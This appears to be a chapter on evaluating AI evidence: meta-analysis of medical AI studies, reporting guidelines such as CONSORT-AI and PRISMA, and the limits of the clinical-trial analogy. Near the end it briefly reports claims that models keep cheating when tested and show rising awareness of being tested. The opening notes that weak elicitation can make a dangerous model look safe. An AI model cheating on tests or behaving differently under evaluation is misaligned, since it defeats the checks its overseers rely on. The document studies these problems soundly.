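Weak elicitation lowers scores, but PROBAST+AI includes no question on elicitation. Reviewers using QUADAS-3 could raise it under the index test. Whether weak elicitation counts as a flaw depends on the claim. Model K, the invented model from the section on dangerous-capability evaluations, scored 24% with a plain prompt and 31% in the strongest set-up. The 24% is a fair estimate of what a casual user would get, but if it is used as evidence that the model can't help a determined attacker, it is biased towards making the model look safe.

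On a *saturated* test, the best models already score close to the maximum. If the answer key is wrong for four of 200 questions, a perfect model will score 98%, and a much weaker one may too, because the questions are easy. A study that uses such a test could be rated at low risk of bias in every domain, since 98% accurately describes how each model did, but the study would still be useless for choosing between them. Reviewers can spot the problem by checking whether older or cheaper models already reach the same score.

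## Combining results from many AI studies

A hospital that wants to know whether AI can read chest X-rays will find many studies with different results. A *systematic review* collects every study that meets stated criteria, assesses their quality and considers them together. It often includes a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results statistically. Doctors tend to trust a pooled result more than any single study, but pooling AI studies can easily produce a precise number that doesn't describe the performance of any model people can use.

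### The steps of a review

Reviewers start with a question narrow enough to show which studies to include. Many frame it under the PICOS headings (population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and study design), as *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* did. For the pneumonia model, the population might be adults who come to an emergency department with a cough, and the comparator might be radiologists reading the same X-rays.

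The reviewers then write a protocol and register it, often in PROSPERO, a public register of reviews. Readers can check whether the reviewers later changed the criteria to exclude an inconvenient study. As in a trial, changes are acceptable if they are declared. *Artificial intelligence-based tongue image analysis for non-invasive screening of gastric cancer* had registered that it would not formally rate the certainty of its evidence, later decided to do so, and disclosed the change.

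The search has to cover several databases, because AI research appears in computing conferences and on preprint sites as well as in medical journals. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with physicians. A search of five databases returned 18,371 records, of which 10,357 were duplicates. The team screened the other 8,014, read 219 articles in full and kept 76, then added seven from other sources for a total of 83.

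Ideally, two people independently select the studies and extract the data. For an accuracy study, they need the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. They appraise each study with a tool such as PROBAST+AI, decide whether to pool the results, and write the report.

### PRISMA and PRISMA-AI

PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Moher, Liberati and colleagues (2009) introduced it, and a 2020 version replaced the original. Review authors document each step and draw a flow diagram of the records they found and excluded.

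As with other reporting guidelines, a team can follow PRISMA and still conduct a weak review. *AI-Based Approaches for the Identification and Quantification of Traumatic Brain Injury* used PRISMA 2020 but reports that it had no registered protocol, that one person selected the studies, and that nobody assessed their risk of bias.

PRISMA-AI, the extension for reviews of AI, does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews* shows that its developers registered the project in May 2022 and planned to publish that year. PRISMA still lists it as under development. Until it appears, review authors have to use PRISMA 2020 and decide for themselves which details of the AI to extract. A sensible minimum would be each model's version, the test date, the source of the test cases and whether they were public.

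PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist published in December 2025, has a similar name but covers reviews that use AI as a tool, for example to screen abstracts. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) write in *PRISMA-trAIce*, on behalf of the PRISMA Executive, that they do not endorse the checklist, because its developers did not follow the Executive's process and gave little information on how they chose the items. The Executive is preparing its own guidance on AI tools.

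### The random-effects model

Suppose five hospitals each test the same version of the pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays.

| Hospital | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 79.6% to 84.4% |
| B | 76% | 73.4% to 78.6% |
| C | 84% | 81.7% to 86.3% |
| D | 78% | 75.4% to 80.6% |
| E | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% |

A reviewer could treat these as one sample of 5,000 X-rays and report 80%, give or take 1.1 points. But chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap between B and C, so the model's true accuracy probably differs between hospitals. A *random-effects model* allows for this:

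yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the result of study i and μ is the average true accuracy across hospitals. The term uᵢ is the difference between the true accuracy at hospital i and that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The model assumes that uᵢ has a normal distribution with variance τ², the *between-study variance*, and that eᵢ has variance sᵢ², which depends on the size of the study.

The simplest way to estimate τ² is to subtract the average sampling variance (1.6) from the variance of the five results (10, in squared percentage points). This gives τ² = 8.4, so the standard deviation of true accuracy across hospitals (τ) is about 2.9 points. About 84% of the variation in the results therefore reflects real differences between hospitals. Reviews report a figure of this kind as I², a measure of *heterogeneity*, which is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce.

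Each study gets a weight wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The pooled estimate is the weighted average of the results, and its standard error is 1/√(Σwᵢ). In this example, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 83%.

That interval concerns the average hospital. A hospital about to buy the model needs the *prediction interval*, the range in which the true accuracy at a new, similar hospital would probably fall:

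μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With k studies, t usually comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For five studies it is 3.18, which gives 80 ± 3.18 × √(8.4 + 2.0), or about 70% to 90%. The review might report 80% (77% to 83%) as its main result, even though the model could plausibly be wrong on three in ten X-rays at the next hospital.

More studies would not close this gap. With 100 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.6 points either side, but the prediction interval would still extend about six points. The prediction interval assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones already studied. It also depends on τ², which can be estimated only roughly from five studies. When accuracies are close to 100%, reviewers usually convert them to log-odds before combining them, because otherwise an interval can extend past 100%.

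### Pooling sensitivity and specificity together

Accuracy studies usually report sensitivity and specificity, and a higher threshold for flagging an X-ray lowers one and raises the other. Suppose three studies test the same model at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 70% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% |
| High | 70% | 98% |

Both simple averages are 86%, and the model does better than that on both measures at the middle threshold. Someone who read only the averages would underrate the model and might not notice that the studies used different thresholds.

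Reviewers use a *bivariate* model, which treats the log-odds of sensitivity and specificity in each study as a pair and assumes that the pairs come from a joint normal distribution. The model has two averages, two between-study variances and a correlation, which is usually negative when thresholds differ. Reviewers can then draw a curve of the trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity, which is more useful than a single point when thresholds vary a lot.

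### Deep learning against clinicians

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) used a hierarchical model to pool pairs in this way. The team searched for studies that compared clinicians with deep learning, the kind of AI used in most modern image-reading systems, on medical images of any disease. They included 82 studies from 31,587 records, and 69 of these gave enough data to calculate accuracy.

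Only 25 studies tested the AI on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and only 14 of those tested AI and clinicians on the same sample. The main comparison therefore rests on 14 studies, about one in six:

| | Deep learning | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity (95% CI) | 87.0% (83.0% to 90.2%) | 86.4% (79.9% to 91.0%) |
| Pooled specificity (95% CI) | 92.5% (85.1% to 96.4%) | 90.5% (80.6% to 95.7%) |

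The paper's conclusion that the two perform equivalently is stronger than its data support. The clinicians' sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%, so either side could have a meaningful advantage. The analysis also used the most accurate result from each study, which favours whichever side had more results to choose from. The paper describes poor reporting as prevalent and recommends standards specific to deep learning, a year before CONSORT-AI appeared.

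### People working with AI

A review can also reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments, depending on what it compares. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the review converts each result to Hedges' g, a standardised effect like those in the antidepressant studies, with a correction for small samples.

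People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). A company could cite the first result to sell its product even though, on average, its customers might do better letting the AI work alone.

The average also combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI identified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81% and the combination 90%. In a companion task on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

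Some of the −0.23 may come from the method. If people and AI have equal true ability, using the higher of their two measured scores makes the baseline too high, just as the best of ten model variants looks better than it is. With 50 measurements in each group, the baseline would be about 0.08 too high, which could explain at most about a third of the loss.

### Language models against physicians

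Takita and colleagues covered 83 studies published from June 2018 to June 2024. The models' pooled accuracy was 52.1% (47.0% to 57.1%). Only 17 of the studies included physicians.

| Physicians compared with the models | Difference in accuracy (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points higher (−2.3 to 22.0) |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points higher (−14.5 to 15.7) |
| Experts | 15.8 points higher (4.4 to 27.1) |

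The result for experts is fairly clear. The interval for non-experts allows a lead of about 15 points in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that AI matches them, although it is often read that way. The team rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets (six cases in one study) and unknown training data. Restricting the analysis to the 20 low-risk studies changed the results little, which is mildly reassuring, although a smaller group of studies is less likely to reveal a difference.

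The 52.1% average is hard to interpret because it combines multiple-choice questions with free-text answers, and results from more than 30 models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could check how much the wording affected the results.

Results can also change with the definition of success. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the diagnoses to consider. If a review pooled final-diagnosis accuracy from some papers with accuracy at listing possible diagnoses from others, the result would mostly depend on which outcome each paper reported.

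### Why AI studies are hard to pool

Standard meta-analysis assumes that each study adds independent evidence. But 54 of the articles in the physician review tested GPT-4, so their results all reflect that model's strengths and weaknesses. If every pair of k results has correlation r, together they carry as much information about language models in general as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent results. For 54 results with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The 54 articles may still provide a lot of information about GPT-4 itself.

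Averaging results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is like pooling trials of two different drugs. The average might fall between the two models' results and describe neither model.

Studies also reuse test questions. If ten papers each test the same model on the same 200 public questions and it scores 70%, a naive analysis counts 2,000 questions and gives a standard error of 1.0 point, when the correct figure for 200 questions is 3.2 points. If the questions are in the training data, all ten papers share the same bias, and averaging can't remove it. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones, and notes that the studies in the physician review drew partly on challenges from prominent medical journals.

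AI scores go out of date much faster than estimates of drug effects. The physician review came out nine months after the last studies it included, and its two most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* has since reported that a more advanced model beat physicians on a wide range of reasoning tasks. The time taken to produce a review adds to the lag that Gringras and Salahshoor found in individual papers.

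Newer comparisons of AI with physicians still have design problems. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that the physicians read a case summary written by another clinician, which suits a language model much better than a doctor, who would normally examine the patient. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as measures of clinical ability, but the comparison can still be fair for written cases.

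Finally, unflattering results may stay unpublished, as happened with antidepressant trials, and no regulator holds a complete file of AI tests. Reviewers check for this with a *funnel plot*, which sets each study's result against its precision. If small studies are published mostly when their results are good, the plot is lopsided. Tests suggested a lopsided plot in the physician review (p = 0.045). They also found one in the human–AI review for the comparison with people alone, but not for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone. Small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons, so a lopsided plot suggests missing results but doesn't prove that any are missing.

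### Multilevel models and regression on model date

Reviewers can model dependence instead of ignoring it. Vaccaro and colleagues had 370 results from 106 experiments, because many experiments had several AI conditions or outcomes. They used a three-level model:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here uⱼ is the deviation that all results from experiment j share, vᵢⱼ is the extra deviation of result i within that experiment, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. These terms keep an experiment with ten outcomes from counting as ten experiments. The analysis also adjusted the standard errors for cases in which several AI groups shared one control group.

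This statistical model still treats two experiments on the same AI system as independent. A review could add a term for each language model and another for each set of test questions, so that 20 papers on GPT-4 would share one deviation from the overall average. The reviewers would need results for several models and several question sets to separate the two terms.

To deal with ageing, reviewers can use *meta-regression*, which replaces the single average with a line:

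yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ might be the model's release date or its score on a general capability index. Suppose models released in January 2023 average 45% and accuracy rises by ten points a year. The pooled average from studies centred on mid-2023 would be 50%, while the fitted line would predict 65% for a model released in January 2025. Reviewers shouldn't extend the line far beyond the newest model in their data. They also need each model's exact version, because publication year is a poor substitute when some researchers test old models.

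### Living reviews

A *living review* adds new studies as they appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone presented one in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), in which AI agents search for, screen, extract and pool studies on a schedule. It covers generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Because the two reviews share so few studies, their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone. However, the −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, because the other roughly 400 didn't measure the AI alone. It shrank to −0.20 when the team removed eight outlying experiments.

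Automation adds its own errors. The screening agent rejected 13,092 of 15,495 records, and the team checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, about 130 papers that deserved a full reading would be missing, and a random sample of 30 rejected records would have a 74% chance of including none of them. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions in its own sample of 30, but the team warns that different models may make similar mistakes. The review also excludes preprints, so it still lags behind the newest models.

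### Declining to pool

When averaging is not the best choice, reviewers can group the results by model and task, show each with its confidence interval, and explain why they differ. PRISMA refers reviewers to SWiM, a reporting guideline for reviews that combine results without pooling effect estimates.

Reporting the studies separately instead of pooling them is usually better when they tested models that nobody would choose between, when most are at high risk of bias in the same direction, or when the prediction interval includes both useless and excellent performance. Pooling ten studies that each overstate accuracy by eight points will produce a figure eight points too high, with a narrow confidence interval that makes it look reliable. A hospital choosing an X-ray reader would learn more from two sound studies of the version on sale than from an average of 80 studies of other models.

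## Whether guidelines change what gets published

Since 2020, CONSORT-AI has asked authors of AI trials to state which version of the system they tested, but most still leave it out. Without that information, a hospital can't look for studies of the version on sale. A guideline seems to change papers mainly when somebody checks the manuscript against it and sends the authors a list of what is missing. Publishing the guideline or recommending it in a journal's instructions does much less.

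### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Most of the evidence comes from comparing journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had better reporting on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant for five. Trial reports in these journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) and about 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size, but they described the treatments no better.

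A ratio of 1.81 can still leave most reports incomplete. If 25% of the trials in other journals described allocation concealment, about 45% of those in endorsing journals would.

Journals could also endorse CONSORT without requiring authors to follow it. The review counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT to authors or required a checklist. It had too little information to tell whether editors checked compliance. More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by then. Even the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a listed endorser, did not require authors to comply. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* found that only six of 43 journals in that field required it.

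Comparing journals that endorse a reporting guideline with those that don't can mislead, because the journals differ in more than their policies. Suppose 60% of large trial reports and 30% of small ones describe allocation concealment, whatever the journal's policy. If large trials make up 80% of the trial reports in endorsing journals and 20% elsewhere, the overall rates will be 54% and 36%. Reports in endorsing journals will look 1.5 times as likely to describe it, even though endorsement had no effect.

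Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, found better reporting in larger trials and in journals with higher impact factors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 50 evaluations they reviewed was randomised, and disclose that three members of the review team lead the CONSORT group.

Before-and-after studies avoid comparing different journals, but they can't separate a guideline's effect from everything else that changed over the same period. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2011), in *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals*, compared 99 trials from 1998 with 107 from 2008. The later trials were 5.7 times as likely to report how the researchers generated the random sequence and 4.1 times as likely to report allocation concealment. *Reporting on covariate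 adjustment in randomised controlled trials* found that 51% of trials specified a primary outcome in 2000 and 65% in 2006. Journal editors began requiring trial registration between those years, so CONSORT may explain only part of the increase.

Progress has also been uneven. Thirty years after the first CONSORT statement, *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* (2026) found that only 25 of 75 trials described allocation concealment.

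### Randomised tests of editorial policies

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning manuscripts or authors to different treatments. Speich and colleagues tested reminders to peer reviewers in two such trials. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested writing templates in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested an expert checker at *BMJ Open* in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, and summarised the earlier trials that make up the other rows of the table.

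| What the researchers tried | Manuscripts analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking authors to submit a checklist (ARRIVE, for animal studies) | – | No clear improvement |
| Giving authors a web-based CONSORT tool at the revision stage | – | No benefit |
| Reminding peer reviewers of ten CONSORT items | 243 trial reports | 69.3% of items complete, against 66.6% |
| Reminding peer reviewers of ten SPIRIT items | 178 protocols | 46.1% of items complete, against 45.6% |
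| Giving authors a template before they write | 37 | 57% of items complete, against 50% |
| Giving students a tool while they wrote up a trial | – | Moderate improvement |
| Sending authors an expert's specific requests | 24 | 1.43 more complete items out of eight |

The trials of reminders are the most informative of the negative results because they were fairly large. In the CONSORT trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so the reminder probably improved less than one item in ten. The trial of templates was too small to rule out a useful effect. Struthers and colleagues randomised 130 authors but received only 37 manuscripts, and the interval ran from about 5 points worse to 18 points better.

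In the trial at *BMJ Open*, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked eight important items in each manuscript. He wrote requests such as "please report the exact method you used to generate the random allocation sequence", with an example from a good paper. The editor sent these to the authors along with the ordinary reviews. Of the nine manuscripts returned after these requests, six reached the maximum score and two others improved. In the control group, three of nine improved, none of them to the maximum.

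The study covered only 24 manuscripts at one journal, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The estimated gain was 1.43 items, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.58. Editors rejected six of the manuscripts after review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate the scores for those six. The benefit disappears under the least favourable assumptions, but these are extreme because they give full marks to every rejected manuscript in the control group.

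The check took 87 minutes per paper on average, and journals may not want to pay a specialist to do it. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether beginners could do it instead. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report and gave them a short online course. Each then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks eight CONSORT topics into yes-or-no questions and prompts the user to compare the primary outcome with the registered one.

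Beginners using COBPeer found 86% of the incompletely reported topics, while the journals' usual reviewers found 20%. The beginners also spotted 61% of switched primary outcomes, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers. But they wrongly flagged 39% of the completely reported topics, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers.

This was a study of accuracy, not a randomised trial, and nobody sent the beginners' findings to authors, so it doesn't show that COBPeer improves published papers. The comparison also favours the beginners, who had only this task, while the usual reviewers were judging the whole paper.

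A journal that wants a guideline to have an effect should therefore have a named person check a short list of important items, send specific requests and withhold acceptance until the authors respond. The jump in registrations after the editors' 2005 rule suggests that the threat of rejection can work. A funder could similarly withhold the last payment of a grant until somebody has checked the report.

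An AI laboratory could have someone outside the evaluation team check its model report before release. Checking one test against all 28 STREAM criteria would take about five hours at the pace of the *BMJ Open* check. None of these trials involved a funder or an AI company, so how well the method would work in those settings is a guess.

### The audit of 65 AI trials

A team that included some of CONSORT-AI's developers checked how completely randomised trials of AI were reported in the two years after the guideline appeared. They searched in September 2022 and found 65 trials submitted after its publication. They scored each trial on 51 items, 37 from the 2010 CONSORT checklist and 14 from CONSORT-AI.

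The median trial met 90% of the items, which sounds reassuring. Individual items tell a different story:

| Item | Trials that met it |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the AI | 100% |
| The AI's output and how it affected decisions | 100% |
| Whether and how others can access the AI or its code | 42% |
| Where to find the full trial protocol | 31% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |

A trial report that omits five of the 51 items still scores 90%. The missing items could be the software version, access to the software, the protocol, the error analysis and the handling of poor inputs. Hospital staff reading that report couldn't tell whether the trial tested the product on sale, whether the researchers switched outcomes, or when the software fails. The average gives each of these items the same weight as stating the intended use, which every trial did.

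The median trial met 12 of the 14 AI items (86%). The two it missed were most likely those on version and access, which had the lowest scores. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted items that didn't apply as met and didn't require the title or abstract to name the type of model.

The audit offers only weak evidence that CONSORT-AI improved reporting. The ten trials that reported using it had a median score of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 trials that mentioned no guideline, but careful authors may be more likely both to use a checklist and to write a complete report.

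Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI, and one more recommended it. The two trials in journals that required it scored 100%, but two trials are too few to show much.

Trials in journals that required the ordinary CONSORT 2010 checklist also scored higher on the AI items, with a median of 86% against 79% in other journals. That checklist has no items on algorithm versions or input data, so it can't have prompted authors to report them. Stricter editors or more experienced authors are a likelier explanation and could also account for some of the apparent benefit of endorsement in the Cochrane review.

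The audit came early enough that many of the trials were probably under way before CONSORT-AI was published. But the scores did not rise over the two years, and most reports in the 2026 review of generative AI trials still left out the system prompt.

Audits of TRIPOD+AI will face the same timing problem, since many recently published studies began before it appeared in 2024. None of the 34 cancer-prediction studies in the earlier review reported following TRIPOD, which gives a rough baseline. DECIDE-AI is harder to audit because a paper can score highly by explaining why the study covered very little.

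### Automated checking

If checking papers against a guideline is what improves reporting, software might make it practical for every journal. CONSORT-NLP, a rule-based program from 2020, was more than 90% accurate on 28 of the 37 CONSORT items. Such rules are hard to adapt to a new guideline, whereas a language model only needs a new prompt.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested how well six models from OpenAI and Anthropic could judge whether reports of 41 AI trials covered each of 11 CONSORT-AI items. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with a published review 86.5% of the time, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, 61.9%. The best model's agreement fell to 81.6% when its answers were compared with the team's own judgments instead.

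The models did poorly on three items:

- **Criteria for input data.** Average agreement was 48.8%. In one trial, GPT-4 gave the patients' age range when the right answer was a minimum image resolution.
- **Algorithm version.** Many authors had given the date when they developed the algorithm instead of a version number, and the models didn't recognise this as an answer.
- **Analysis of errors.** The models' judgements were unreliable here too, perhaps because the item is complex.

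The last two are among the items that authors most often leave out, so the models were weak where a journal most needs help. The checklist may be partly at fault. The people who audited the 65 trials also found it hard to tell the criteria for input data from the handling of poor inputs, and disagreed about it several times. Human raters in the language-model study agreed only moderately with the published review (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

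An agreement rate of 86.5% is also less impressive than it looks. If the typical AI trial reports about 86% of the AI items, as in the audit, a program that marked every item as "reported" would agree with a human about 86% of the time. The 41 trials may have been less complete, which would make the models' task harder. But a journal needs to know what share of the *missing* items a checker finds, and the study doesn't report this clearly. Its "recall" is calculated with the usual formula for precision, the share of items marked as reported that really were.

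Luo and colleagues refined their prompt on five trials until GPT-4 was at least 85% accurate. They write that they excluded those five from the final test, but they report results for all 41 trials in the published review. If the five were included, the scores are slightly too high.

The team ran the tests in April 2024, and current models would probably do better. But even a perfect checker could only compare the text with the list, so it could confirm that a paper gives a version number but not that the number is right. A sensible use for now would be to have a model draft the requests to authors and a person check them before the editor sends them. This might cut the 87 minutes considerably, although nobody in these studies tested it.

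### Criticisms of reporting guidelines

Good evidence supports the complaint that checklists encourage box-ticking. Every manuscript in the *BMJ Open* trial arrived with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet on average the authors had adequately reported fewer than five of the eight core items. The journal's editors sometimes overlooked the checklist requirement, and four of the 28 trial reports they sent for review during the study had none. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) found that 67 of 222 systematic reviews had used PRISMA 2020 but that none followed it completely.

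These findings show that submitted checklists have little value unless someone reads them. The checklists did help the PhD student find the relevant passages, and Blanco and colleagues cite a dental journal where reporting improved markedly once editors checked papers against CONSORT.

Critics also argue that there are too many checklists. In the *BMJ Open* trial, 19 of the 24 manuscripts needed at least one CONSORT extension. Eighteen tested something other than a drug. CONSORT has an extension for such trials, but the researchers dropped it from their check because editors weren't asking for it and authors weren't sending it. Struthers and colleagues originally wanted to combine several guidelines in one template, but the result was too long and unwieldy, and some extensions had restrictive licences.

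The team behind the audit of 65 trials suggests that authors could select their study type when they submit a paper and automatically receive the matching checklist. This would save them a search, but it may come too late to change much. In a pilot study that Struthers and colleagues describe, 20 authors received the appropriate checklist at submission, and five added anything to their methods. Those five went from reporting 63% of the items to 74%, an average gain of less than three percentage points across all 20. Checking a short core list, as Blanco's and Chauvin's teams did, looks more promising than asking authors to complete every list that applies.

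The most serious criticism is that guidelines may produce better reports of equally poor studies. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* examined 4,715 trials and found no significant change in the share at high risk of bias over five decades. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials across medicine from 1966 to 2018, found that methods had improved but still urgently needed to get better. Neither study can show what CONSORT contributed.

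A flat share of high-risk trials can also hide a real improvement in methods. When a report leaves out how researchers concealed the allocation, reviewers rate the risk as "unclear". If reporting improves, some of those trials turn out to have concealed it poorly and move into the high-risk group, which can offset improvements elsewhere. In the acupuncture study, reviewers rated 63% of trials as unclear on allocation concealment and 20% as high risk, so they could confirm that it was sound in only about 17%. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* found a similar gap in 989 trials from Cochrane reviews, 61% of which were rated "unclear" on allocation concealment.

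Better reports would at least let reviewers tell sound trials from unsound ones. A guideline can improve a trial's design only if researchers read it while they can still change that design. Only one randomised test in the table, the one on SPIRIT reminders, dealt with protocols, and it measured how complete they were, not how sound the designs were.

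## Where the clinical-trial analogy holds and where it breaks

Almost all the evidence that checking reports improves them comes from medical journals. Whether a company testing a frontier model should adopt medicine's reporting practices depends on how closely its test resembles a clinical trial.

### The case for the comparison

Clinical trials and AI evaluations have a lot in common. Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own drugs, and AI companies still do much of their safety testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Both kinds of company can measure many outcomes and publish only the flattering ones, and they use the results to justify decisions that could hurt many people. Few readers can repeat a five-year trial, and hardly any can rerun a test that used private questions on an unreleased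 model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* argues from cases in which companies misled people about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, tobacco companies promoted flawed research that made smoking look safe, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The paper concedes that not every lesson from other fields will carry over to AI.

The philosopher Alex London made a different argument in 2019. Doctors often know that a drug works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers explained how it relieves pain. Trials don't require such an explanation because they measure whether patients do better. Nobody can fully explain the outputs of a large AI model either, so London proposed judging AI by similar evidence.

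Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) argue in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that the success of drug trials doesn't prove that trials will work for AI, but suggests a research strategy worth trying. Borrowing methods from another field can fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin treated atoms as vortices, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea because the methods for studying vortices revealed little about atoms. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that AI researchers can adapt clinical procedures but can't copy them unchanged. The workshop behind *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reached a similar view, mainly because an AI system may change after the study.

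### Test questions that sample no population

A typical trial estimates the average effect of a fixed treatment on a defined group of patients. In a benchmark, the questions take the place of the patients, but they usually don't come from a defined group. For example, there is no list of all the biology problems a terrorist might bring to a chatbot.

Suppose a model answers 90% of factual questions and 40% of planning questions correctly. It would score 80% on a benchmark with 80% factual questions and 20% planning questions, and 50% if those proportions were reversed. Both scores are correct for their mix of questions. For a medical test, a hospital could find the relevant mix by counting its own patients, but there may be nothing comparable to count for a benchmark. The confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of mix, since it covers only the chance variation from drawing these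 questions from a larger pool of similar ones.

Clinical trials, like AI evaluations, rarely use random samples, so the lack of random sampling is a weaker objection to the analogy than it looks. Trials enrol volunteers at hospitals that agree to take part. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, and doctors then judge whether the volunteers resemble their own patients. Evaluators can help readers make the same judgement by describing where the test questions came from and reporting scores for each type of question.

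Some tests do sample a real population. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers used anonymised conversations from a recent product to see how a new model would behave in the same situations. This method is better at finding common problems than rare ones, since a sample of ordinary conversations may include no one trying to build a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private.

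Random assignment carries over to AI evaluation wherever there are two conditions to compare, so the analogy fits uplift studies best. Evaluators can sometimes make a closer comparison than a drug trial allows. *Model Medicine* (2026) points out that researchers can copy a model and change only one of the copies. A drug trial can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. A company that wants to know whether a new safety filter works should therefore run the model with and without the filter on the same requests and report the difference.

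### Models that change in weeks

A drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trials, but an AI company may replace its model before anyone has written up the test. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the leading companies release models every few weeks or months, while academic papers take far longer.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, gave an extreme example. peralice had just written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, a new Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, seemed to be an exception.

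Guidelines can take years to write. The STARD-AI team published its protocol in 2021, about four years before its checklist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI assume the treatment doesn't change, although both do cover software versions.

A checklist can outlast many models. Readers in 2030 will need to know who wrote the answer key as much as readers in 2021 did. Items tied to one generation of products, such as whether reasoning mode was on, go out of date faster, but a small group could update those every few months without revising the rest.

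A long sequence of trials before each AI release is probably not realistic. Medicine has a shorter route for products that change often. Flu vaccines get new strains almost every year, and American regulators don't require a new efficacy trial each time, because the manufacturing process and the tests stay the same. An AI company could likewise register one evaluation protocol and run it unchanged on every new version. Readers could then follow the scores from version to version and would notice if the company dropped a test.

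### Elicitation as dose

Ratti and Zuchowski draw on the idea that a drug does not treat patients by itself. Trials establish that a certain dose, on a certain schedule, helps certain patients. A model's score similarly depends on elicitation, so reporting a score without elicitation details is like reporting a drug result without the dose. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR work in which better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than a new model version did.

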